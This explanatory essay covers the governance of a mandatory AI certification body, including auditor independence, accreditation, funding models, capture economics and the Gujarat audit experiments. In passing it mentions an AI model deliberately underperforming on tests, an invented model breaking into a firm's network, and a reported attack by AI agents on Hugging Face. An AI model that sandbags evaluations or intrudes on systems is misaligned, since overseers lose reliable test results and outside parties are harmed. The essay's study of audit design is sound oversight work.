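# Governing a Mandatory AI Certification Body: Independence, Accreditation of Auditors and Funding

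## What a mandatory AI certification system consists of

A mandatory AI certification system consists of laws, technical criteria and institutions that let a company release an AI system, or keep it in use, only if an outside party has confirmed that the AI system or the company meets stated requirements. Governments have long run such systems for aircraft, medicines and many medical devices. For AI, much of the debate concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Each law defines this group differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, an act of July 2026 that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

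*Certification* is a formal decision, based on evidence, that a system or a developer's practices meet stated requirements. It is mandatory when a system cannot be released or stay in use without it. A *certification authority* runs the scheme. It grants, refuses or withdraws certificates, or supervises the organisations that do. An authority is unlikely to have the staff to examine every system itself, so it relies on *auditors*, outside organisations that check a developer's systems or practices. A separate body checks auditors and certifiers through *accreditation*, a formal finding that they are competent and impartial for a stated kind of work.

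These meanings closely follow the vocabulary in ISO/IEC's international standard *Conformity assessment* (2020). Under that standard, only a third party can certify, meaning someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A consultant from another firm who audits a company on its behalf and under its control does not qualify, because they count as part of the company.

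### One model, from application to certificate

Suppose that an invented developer, Halden, has trained a new model, Halden 2, and wants to sell access to it.

The legislature's statute forbids the release of models above a set training size without a certificate, names the authority, sets the penalties and lists the dangers it covers, such as expert help with biological weapons or cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight. A standards body writes the tests, because they will change too often to be set by statute. Its criteria might cover how often the model may give usable answers to a fixed set of weapons questions, how hard testers must try to break the safeguards, and who inside the company may copy the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model).

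An accreditor has examined the staff, methods and other contracts of the firms that want to audit. It has accredited one of them for cyber and biological testing but not for judging how a company is run. Halden therefore needs a second auditor, or a consortium of the kind that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests where no single organisation has all the expertise. The government may add a further step, *designation*, in which it decides that an auditor may do work that a particular law requires or recognises. Recent US laws and bills use the term *independent verification organization*, or IVO, for an auditor designated or licensed to assess AI systems. The EU's counterpart is the *notified body*, a private or public organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

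Halden applies by filing a description of the model, its expected uses and the results of its own tests. The auditors also ask for a version of the model without its usual refusals, the training records, and interviews with staff, none of which a customer would get. They find that a patient attacker can get the model to write working attack code. Halden strengthens the safeguard, and the auditors test again and record both the failure and the repair in their report.

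After receiving the auditors' report, the authority decides whether to grant a certificate. ISO/IEC splits this stage into a review of the evidence, a decision on whether it demonstrates conformity, and an attestation, which is the statement that the applicant can show to others. The authority can send the report back with questions, refuse the application, or order a *back-check*, in which someone else repeats part of the audit to test whether the first auditor reported truthfully. It grants Halden a twelve-month certificate that covers access only through Halden's own servers.

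The repeated checks that keep a certificate valid are called surveillance. In month four, Halden gives the model tools that let it work alone for days. Because the auditors never tested that, Halden has to apply again for the new version. In month seven, a customer reports that the model has broken into another firm's network, and the authority suspends the part of the certificate that covers autonomous work. The suspension ends if Halden's repair passes a new test. If the repair fails, the authority withdraws the certificate and Halden must take the product off the market.

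### What the certificate covers

Halden's certificate was for a model, but it could have been for something else. That choice greatly affects what a buyer or a government can conclude from the certificate.

A hospital might build a triage assistant on Halden 2, with its own instructions, patient data and links to other software. That assistant is a deployed product, and it can fail in ways that no test of Halden 2 alone would reveal. However, Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

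Management-system certificates are the kind most familiar from other industries. For AI, an auditor uses the ISO/IEC 42001 standard to check whether a company has set up procedures for developing and using AI and runs them effectively. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, distinguishes this from product certification, which follows a different standard and ends in a finding about a particular system. A company could hold a management-system certificate and still ship a dangerous model, because the certificate doesn't require anyone to test the model.

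An audit of safety practices also looks at the company, but it focuses on particular dangers and promises, such as whether the developer secured its weights as it said it would and whether the people responsible for safety can stop a release. The Illinois act requires roughly this sort of audit, covering compliance with the act and the internal controls behind it. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the whole organisation because harm can arise from a model that the company uses only internally, which is a serious problem for any scheme that acts only at release. A certificate for practices can cover internal use and remains valid after a model update, but it is weaker evidence about any one model.

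One certification procedure can cover both a provider's processes and a specific AI system. Kuch and Kirmes explain that where the EU's AI Act calls for a notified body, that body audits the provider's quality management system and inspects the AI system's technical documentation.

Certification differs from evaluation and auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An evaluation can produce a score without a pass mark. An audit compares findings with requirements set beforehand, or establishes whether a company's claims are accurate. Certification adds a formal decision on whether the requirements are met. An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to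 models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). This access makes evaluation possible, but it is not certification because it does not lead to a finding that a model meets a requirement.

A licence permits a person or firm to carry on an activity. If a law requires a certificate before a model can be released, the certificate is close to a licence for that model. A legislature can also license the company or the auditor. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two measures that deal only with auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them, and California's AB 1405 bars anyone outside a state registry from offering or conducting AI audits.

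### Independence, accreditation and funding

Halden's story left out who chose the auditors, who accredited them and who paid them. Most disagreements about the design of a certification system concern these three questions, and each involves smaller choices that a legislature can settle separately.

Independence depends on who appoints the authority's head, who can dismiss that person, and on what grounds. In each case, it also depends on who selects the auditor and who decides how much of the report the public may read. A scheme can have strict rules for the authority but lax ones for the audit. In Illinois, the developer retains the auditor, receives the report and publishes a redacted copy within 30 days, so the company being audited controls both the choice of auditor and the publication of the report. The concern at both levels is *regulatory capture*, the steering of a regulator or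 auditor towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public's.

ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditor can be independent without being impartial. Nobody at Halden can give the auditor orders, yet the auditor may hope for next year's contract, or may have helped to design the controls it is now examining. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of large AI companies signed an accord in which the companies undertook to work with "independent auditors" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the text defines neither who qualifies nor what independence requires, and raises the case of auditors who examine controls they helped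 to design. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound, because two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour.

A legislature must also decide how much public power to give to private parties. In *delegation*, a regulator transfers checking or approval work to private persons, sometimes the manufacturer's own employees. A *self-regulatory organization*, or SRO, has more power because it also writes and enforces binding rules. It is a private body, funded by the industry and supervised by a government agency.

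A certification system must decide how narrowly to define each accreditation. A single approval for "AI auditing" would let accountants test for biological weapons risk and biologists assess a company's board. Brundage and colleagues instead propose tiers and specialty endorsements. The system must also decide who oversees accredited auditors, and what power that overseer has to inspect their work and revoke their accreditation. The same paper recommends an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the US. Many of its authors belong to organisations that assess AI systems or promote such assessment, so they have an interest in calling for a larger profession. But the shortage is real. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) relays to accountants a newspaper column's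 complaint that the Illinois statute describes a profession that does not exist.

A funding arrangement sets who pays, whom they pay and how the amount is calculated. Under *developer-pays*, known in credit rating as issuer-pays, the audited company chooses its auditor and pays it directly. A developer could instead pay the authority, which would then hire the auditor. The developer would bear the same cost but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The authority's own budget can come from two common charges on industry. A *user fee* is what a company pays a regulator for a particular application or service. A *levy* is a compulsory charge on a whole class of companies, whether or not they apply for anything that year. Illinois combines developer-pays for the audit with what amounts to a levy for the state agency, whose costs the large frontier developers share pro rata.

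Developers can split an authority's costs "pro rata" in more than one way. If an authority costs $30 million a year and six developers share the bill equally, each pays $5 million, and if one leaves the market, the others pay $6 million each. Dividing the bill by revenue would charge smaller firms less, but the authority might then get most of its income from one or two of the companies it has to judge. AI audits also have an unusual expense, the cost of running the models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, puts the bill for one investigation at $400,000 in tokens, the units in which developers charge for a model's use. In that investigation, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and OpenAI paid for the tokens.

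### Why AI is harder to certify than an aircraft or a drug

AI systems change faster after approval than aircraft or drugs do. An aircraft type keeps most of its design for years, a pharmacy sells the same compound that the regulator examined, and regulators have procedures for handling changes to either. AI developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and users keep finding new uses for both, so an annual certificate may be out of date by its sixth month. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks". They would attach explicit conditions to each finding and let it lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. They would also examine slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, and use continuous automated monitoring for fast-moving ones.

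The tests are also immature. Kuch and Kirmes maintain that general certification procedures already suit AI, but that agreed measures, thresholds and test methods are still missing for properties such as data bias or model robustness. They write that auditors have to assess complex neural networks indirectly, through management systems and monitoring. Their account describes European rules as of 2024, and some standards have surely advanced since. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and adds that there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

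Unlike a wing or a tablet, an AI model may perform badly on purpose during a test, a possibility that Brundage and colleagues take seriously. The company may also mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for AI audits, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, so no auditor could currently meet a legal requirement to rule out such deception.

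Very few companies train frontier models, so an auditor that loses one client may lose a large part of its income, and an authority has few past cases from which to learn what predicts failure. Those same companies employ many of the people who understand the systems best and hold most of the information about them. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between industry and audit work. However, a long cooling-off period would shut out many of the few people able to do the job, a drawback they do not discuss at length here.

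As of December 2026, none of the US measures described above made the release of a frontier model depend on a certificate. Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028 and fine developers that skip them. The White House accord and California's IVO scheme are voluntary, and the scheme's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly states that it creates no duty to undergo an audit. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, came closer. It required some high-risk systems to get a notified body's approval before carrying the CE mark that gives access to the European market, but let other high-risk systems rely on the provider's own declaration.

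## Economic theory of paid auditors and captured regulators

AI certification schemes are too new to show whether an authority would stay independent of developers, or whether auditors would report everything they find. Economists have modelled both problems in other industries since the 1970s. Their models show which conditions a safeguard needs in order to work, but do not estimate how often an AI auditor would lie.

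### Why companies may want regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has, and assumed that companies and politicians both use it rationally. An industry can seek four things from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, rules that hold back substitutes or promote complementary products, and fixed prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer entry control to subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms until little of it was left for the existing ones. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

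Voters tolerate such rules because each rule costs each of them very little. Suppose a rule moves $200 million a year from 100 million consumers to four companies. Each consumer loses $2, too little to justify spending an evening reading about the rule, while each company gains $50 million, enough to hire many lobbyists.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. As his theory predicted, US states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because they carried freight over longer distances. But when he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. He also accepted that some regulation plainly hurts the regulated industry, though he thought this exceptional. ProMarket's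 *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

A mandatory AI certificate could easily become an entry barrier. A $5 million audit bill is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year and 10% for one that earns $50 million. The larger company could sincerely support a demanding scheme and still profit when it keeps rivals out. A revenue threshold like the $500 million one in the Illinois act protects small developers but not new auditors, because firms that are already accredited gain from any rule that makes accreditation harder to get.

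Stigler criticized reformers who preached at regulators. He thought that getting a different kind of commission required changing its political support and rewarding commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. For an AI authority, the same advice applies to reappointment and later careers as well as pay.

### The price of a supervisor's silence

Stigler's theory largely leaves out what happens inside a regulatory agency. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models the agency as a supervisor between a legislature and a firm. The legislature cannot see the firm's costs. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that they are low, and can hide that proof but cannot forge it. If the supervisor hides the proof, the firm collects more than it needs, so the firm has a reason to pay the supervisor to hide it.

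Suppose that the supervisor's silence is worth $10 million to the firm, and that each dollar the firm spends on favours is worth only 50 cents to the supervisor, since a promised job is a clumsier payment than cash. The supervisor can then gain up to $5 million by keeping quiet. The legislature could offer the supervisor more than $5 million for the proof, or it could reduce the amount the firm gains from silence. Laffont and Tirole emphasised the second response, reducing what interest groups have at stake in regulation. One method is a "low-powered" incentive scheme, under which the firm keeps only a small part of any cost saving. The firm then gains less from the supervisor's silence, but it also has less reason to cut costs.

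They also disagreed with Stigler's view that regulation simply goes to the highest bidder. In their model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping the legislature uninformed, because a supervisor can help it just by withholding a report.

In AI certification, the hidden proof would be a failed test. If a certificate is all or nothing and the AI model is worth billions, the developer gains a great deal from an official's silence. An authority that can also grant a narrow certificate, for a few customers or without autonomous use, reduces that gain. Sending the raw test results to a second agency narrows the information gap. However, the economic model assumes that the proof is unambiguous, and an official could slant the interpretation of AI test results without hiding anything.

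### When honesty pays an auditor

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a more direct temptation. Suppose that Halden's auditor has found a serious flaw in Halden 2. A truthful bad report will lose the client with probability *q*, and the client is worth *R* in future profit. If the auditor instead files a false good report, someone will catch it with probability *p*, and that will cost the auditor *L* in fines, lost accreditation and lost business. On average, the truth costs *qR* and the lie costs *pL*, so honesty pays when

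*pL* > *qR*.

With *R* at $10 million and *q* at 0.5, a truthful report costs the auditor $5 million on average. If *L* is $20 million, *p* must exceed 25% to make lying more expensive than telling the truth. Compared with a truthful report, lying leaves the auditor $1 million better off on average when *p* is 20% and $1 million worse off when *p* is 30%.

Random assignment lowers *q*. If the authority draws the auditor's name from a pool each year and sets the fee, Halden can't punish a bad report by hiring someone else. Halden may keep some influence, for instance through complaints that get an auditor removed from the pool. If that leaves *q* at 0.05, the threshold falls to 2.5%. But random assignment covers only audits, so an auditor that also sells Halden consulting work could still lose that income over a bad report.

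Back-checks raise *p* without changing the threshold. If the authority repeats 30% of audits, and a repeat exposes a false report four times out of five, back-checks alone bring *p* to 24%, just short of what the example requires. An independent 5% chance that a whistleblower or an accident exposes the false report would raise *p* to about 28%. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random assignment and back-checks together.

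Heavier penalties raise *L* without requiring the authority to hire anyone, so they look like the cheapest reform. When *L* is $50 million, a detection rate just above 10% is enough. However, an auditor cannot pay more than it owns. If it has only $15 million to lose, a $50 million fine deters it no more than a $15 million fine would, and the required detection rate rises to 33%.

A fixed term affects both *q* and *R*. If Halden can neither dismiss the auditor during the term nor renew the contract, the auditor loses no future work from Halden by giving it a bad report. If Halden can dismiss the auditor early, the auditor risks losing only the remaining years. If those are worth $5 million, the threshold is 12.5%. A renewable term is much weaker protection, because in the final year the auditor could lose the whole next contract. Frequent changes of auditor also have a drawback, since each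 new one must learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an auditor's other clients also affect its incentive to report honestly. An auditor expects to earn more from an existing client than the work costs, because switching is expensive for both sides. DeAngelo called this surplus a client-specific quasi-rent. The auditor loses it if the client leaves, so the client has leverage over the auditor. But the auditor would also lose the surplus from its other clients if they discovered that it had lied. Large audit firms have more of this surplus to lose, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent than small ones.

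In the worked example, the $20 million loss could consist of two other clients worth $10 million each. An auditor with only one other client would need *p* to exceed 50%, while one with ten others would need it to exceed 5%. This is a problem for frontier AI because it has few developers. If six developers divided their work evenly among three auditors, each auditor would have only one other client to lose. A single auditor for all six would lower the threshold to 10%, but the authority could hardly close its only auditor.

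DeAngelo's bond also fails if the auditor's other clients would welcome leniency. Developers might, and the authority would then have to impose the loss itself by withdrawing accreditation. A firm's size also doesn't help much if the partner in charge earns a bonus that depends on one client.

The honesty condition does not account for honest mistakes. A careful auditor can miss a flaw, and an authority may be unable to tell a mistake from a lie. Suppose that careful auditors pass a dangerous model in 10% of audits, and that half of those mistakes are later discovered. If the authority punishes every discovered mistake as fraud, an honest auditor expects to lose $1 million per audit when *L* is $20 million, and $5 million when *L* is $100 million. Many auditors would raise their fees, refuse the riskiest models or leave the market. An authority that imposes heavy penalties therefore needs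 a rule that separates negligence and fraud from reasonable mistakes.

A shared outlook is harder to deal with. An auditor who trained with the developer's staff and shares their view of which dangers are realistic may sincerely file a wrong report. Penalties don't deter an auditor who believes the report is true, although a back-check by people from another background might catch the error. The condition also doesn't cover hopes of a job at the client, because those belong to individual employees rather than the firm. Random assignment can reduce the firm's *q* to zero without making an employee any less eager to impress Halden.

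### Shopping for a good report

Even honest auditors can mislead the public if the client decides which reports to publish. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models this problem and was written after the collapse of top-rated securities in 2007 and 2008. In the model, an issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency sets a fee and examines the investment with an imperfect method. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it. Some investors take published ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. If the agency knowingly overrated an investment that later defaults, investors find out and ignore its ratings from then on.

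No issuer buys an unfavorable rating, so in the honesty condition *q* is 1 and *R* is the fee. The agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds the value of the reputation it expects to lose. Inflated ratings are more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer defaults expose them.

Bolton and colleagues found that one truthful agency serves the market better than two, provided that enough investors are trusting, because an issuer who consults several agencies can publish the good ratings and withhold the rest. Suppose a truthful agency mistakes a bad investment for a good one 20% of the time. If the agencies' errors are independent, the issuer of a bad investment has a 36% chance of getting at least one good rating from two agencies and a 67% chance from five. Two truthful agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings.

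The remedies depend on one another. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three main rating agencies that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In the model, upfront payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still hide a bad one. Requiring disclosure of every rating prevents this. But an agency that has already been paid may do as little work as possible, and in the extreme case its rating is no better than a coin toss. Bolton and colleagues therefore added public oversight of rating methods.

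An AI developer could shop in the same way, by confidentially hiring three auditors and filing only the most favorable report. The authority could require developers to register every audit before it begins and auditors to send every report directly to the authority. Informal shopping would be harder to stop, because an auditor can hint at its likely view before signing a contract.

AI certification has one advantage over credit rating, which is that the authority can employ experts to read the reports sceptically, whereas the readers of credit ratings are whichever investors happen to be in the bond market. But a default is easy to see, while investigators may never trace a harm from an AI system to the flaw that an auditor passed over, which makes *p* smaller.

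### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes using competition among private firms to improve regulation. It argues that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to make choices about values. Under the proposal, the government sets the outcomes that regulation must achieve and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company must buy the services of one of them, but may choose which and may switch. These private regulators have more power than an auditor because they write detailed requirements, check compliance and can impose penalties. US bills on independent verification organizations share some of these features.

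Hadfield and Clark consider the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. In their example, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which deliberately tries to make models produce harmful output. An expert group decides which firms' methods justify "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state groups make certain toxins. The group re-examines the firms often and, over time, replaces this general principle with more exact measures.

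In this design, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that misses the government's targets risks losing its licence. A regulator with a cheaper and better test would win business, so investors would have a reason to fund such tests. Private regulators could also hold licences from several countries, so developers would not have to deal with a separate system in each.

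The obvious objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator they can find. This design deliberately lets developers switch regulators, which makes *q* large in the honesty condition. Models of credit rating support the objection. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, found that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings under competition than under monopoly. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (2013), competition lowers fees, so agencies put in less effort and make more mistakes. Errors are also larger in their model when the rated firm orders the rating than when investors do.

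Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators may help their clients cheat. They reply that the government would measure results and suspend or revoke licences, and that competitors would have a reason to expose a regulator that won business through leniency. The government would also watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. They attribute the failure of credit rating before 2008 partly to a lack of formal government oversight and to the agencies' protection from liability.

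This reply is strongest where there are many companies and results are easy to count, as with crashes of self-driving cars. It is much weaker for frontier models. If each model had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, a regulator with ten such models would see one catastrophe a century on average. No government could judge the regulator by that record, so officials would have to run their own attacks on the models or repeat the regulator's tests. With six frontier developers, watching five regulators would be hardly less work than watching the developers directly. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that two or three companies could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. The threat to revoke a regulator's licence is also less believable if no other firm can take over its work.

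Clark works at Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate, but the article acknowledges that regulatory markets need well-funded public oversight and technical experts inside government, and that they cannot make up for a lack of political will.

### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to examine which government payments would keep private regulators careful. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. The companies race to bring a new capability to market, and one that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. A regulator can choose high-quality regulation, which costs it one unit of profit and detects 60% of unsafe companies, or low-quality regulation, which costs nothing extra and detects none. Companies see that choice before they decide how to behave. Over time, regulators and companies tend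 to copy their more successful peers.

The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Alternatively, it can offer what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, a payment to every regulator that the government takes back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. With payments of 1.2 units, their formulas give a regulator these profits:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
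|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a good regulator deters companies from behaving badly and then has nobody to catch. A larger bounty would make high-quality regulation profitable while companies were reckless, but regulators would lose that income once companies became careful. Regulators would then cut their spending, and companies would go back to taking risks.

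The vigilant incentive rewards high-quality regulators when companies are safe only under such regulators. But if companies become safe regardless of who regulates them, a low-quality regulator earns six times as much as a high-quality one, and regulatory standards fall until unsafe behaviour returns.

The figures for the vigilant incentive depend on the government always discovering what a regulator missed. If the government discovers a miss only with probability *m*, a low-quality regulator keeps its payment whenever the miss goes undiscovered, and high quality is worthwhile for a regulator only if *m* times the payment exceeds the one-unit cost. With a payment of 1.2 units, the government would have to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovered only 25%, it would have to pay more than 4 units. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government able to monitor AI companies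 independently.

Bova and colleagues' model does not settle the objection about leniency, because it matches companies with regulators, and no regulator in the model loses a client by being strict. They do expect real companies to pay more for a favourable evaluation. That would widen the profit gap between low and high quality, so the government would have to pay more too.

Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly and detects the same 60% of unsafe ones. The government deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when society would have gained from speed. Private regulators did this less, because they stopped investing in detection where it could not change what companies did. But once the harm to outsiders is large enough, they found, overregulation is no longer an important concern. Their results therefore give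 a government less reason to prefer private regulators to its own inspectors for the most dangerous models, if it can recruit equally good ones.

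## Experiments on auditors' honesty

In 2009 the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants in western India, let four economists change the rules for about half of the plants in part of its mandatory audit scheme. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened over the next two years. The new rules included random assignment of auditors and back-checks, the two safeguards that, under the honesty condition, should most strengthen auditors' incentive to report truthfully.

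### How plants bought their audits

A court had ordered the scheme in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm, whose staff were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's pollution and report to both the plant and the regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper, since the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could decertify firms that filed false reports.

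Low prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

To learn the true pollution levels, the economists hired engineering colleges to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Auditors working under the old rules had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Some very clean plants were also reported as just below the limit, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring.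 Across all the air and water pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

The old scheme therefore already had a form of rotation and a severe penalty, but neither kept auditors honest. In the honesty condition, *L* was large on paper but *p* was close to zero, because the regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

### Four changes at once

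The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of an average audit plus a small profit. The colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced checks, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they had no clients to protect.

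In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, which cut the share of false "legal" readings from 29% to about 5%. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from better firms joining the trial. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, while the colleges put 14% there.

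About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre. The average at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment was 191 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit was 30.

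Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. A plant could make a large cut and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The average reduction also depends on a few extreme readings in the control group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The economists had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, such as those plants' records of past violations, but the evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on auditors' honesty.

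The dirtiest plants responded most because the regulator was most likely to penalise them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report changed a plant's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on it. An AI authority that receives accurate audits but never refuses a certificate should expect developers to change little in response.

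### Which change did the work

The trial can't show which parts of the new rules mattered, because every plant under them got the whole package. The sample of 473 plants was too small to measure each part's effect separately, and the economists also doubted that some parts would work alone. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can pick a lenient one. If a plant must accept a random auditor but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take samples. And if nobody checks the auditor's work, the auditor can accept higher pay without doing a better audit.

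There is tentative evidence that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling gradually, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began at the start of the second year. Control plants showed no such jump, but anything else that changed at that time for the plants under the new rules could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped. Late in the trial the colleges began to check control plants too, and audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at control plants.

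A legislature that adopts only random assignment therefore cannot count on an 80% fall in false reports.

### From trial to policy

Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the trial, the state's revised scheme of January 2015 included random allocation of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic experts, but 3ie's list does not include accuracy pay. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the software that has drawn auditors' names since March 2015, so that neither officials nor auditors choose who audits whom. J-PAL is the economists' own research network, but a later order supports its account. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders On Allotment* (2020) shows that the regulator still planned to allot auditors "through randomization" for 2020–21.

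Duflo and colleagues measured results for only two years, so adoption doesn't prove that the gains lasted. They also warned that back-checkers might in time start to collude with auditors. Gujarat was unusually ready for reform. 3ie notes that the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the old system was failing, and that a court was overseeing it.

Other Indian schemes have copied parts of the design. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to choose auditors at random and pay them itself, and to charge the audited plants a fixed annual fee. Plants with investments of 500 million rupees or more pay 25,000 rupees. But Odisha exempts these plants from routine inspection in exchange for an audit report, which removes one way of catching a false report.

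National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment too, but leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid. It also reports that nearly half of the posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so the boards may struggle to check the auditors or punish violations. The scheme has no results yet. In March 2026 the government chose the National Productivity Council to run it, and in late May the council was still preparing the application forms for auditors.

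### Random auditors, targeted inspections

The same economists tested whether chance is also a good way to choose which plants to inspect, in Gujarat at about the same time. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections for a group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for a violation, but that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those with emissions at least five times the limit.

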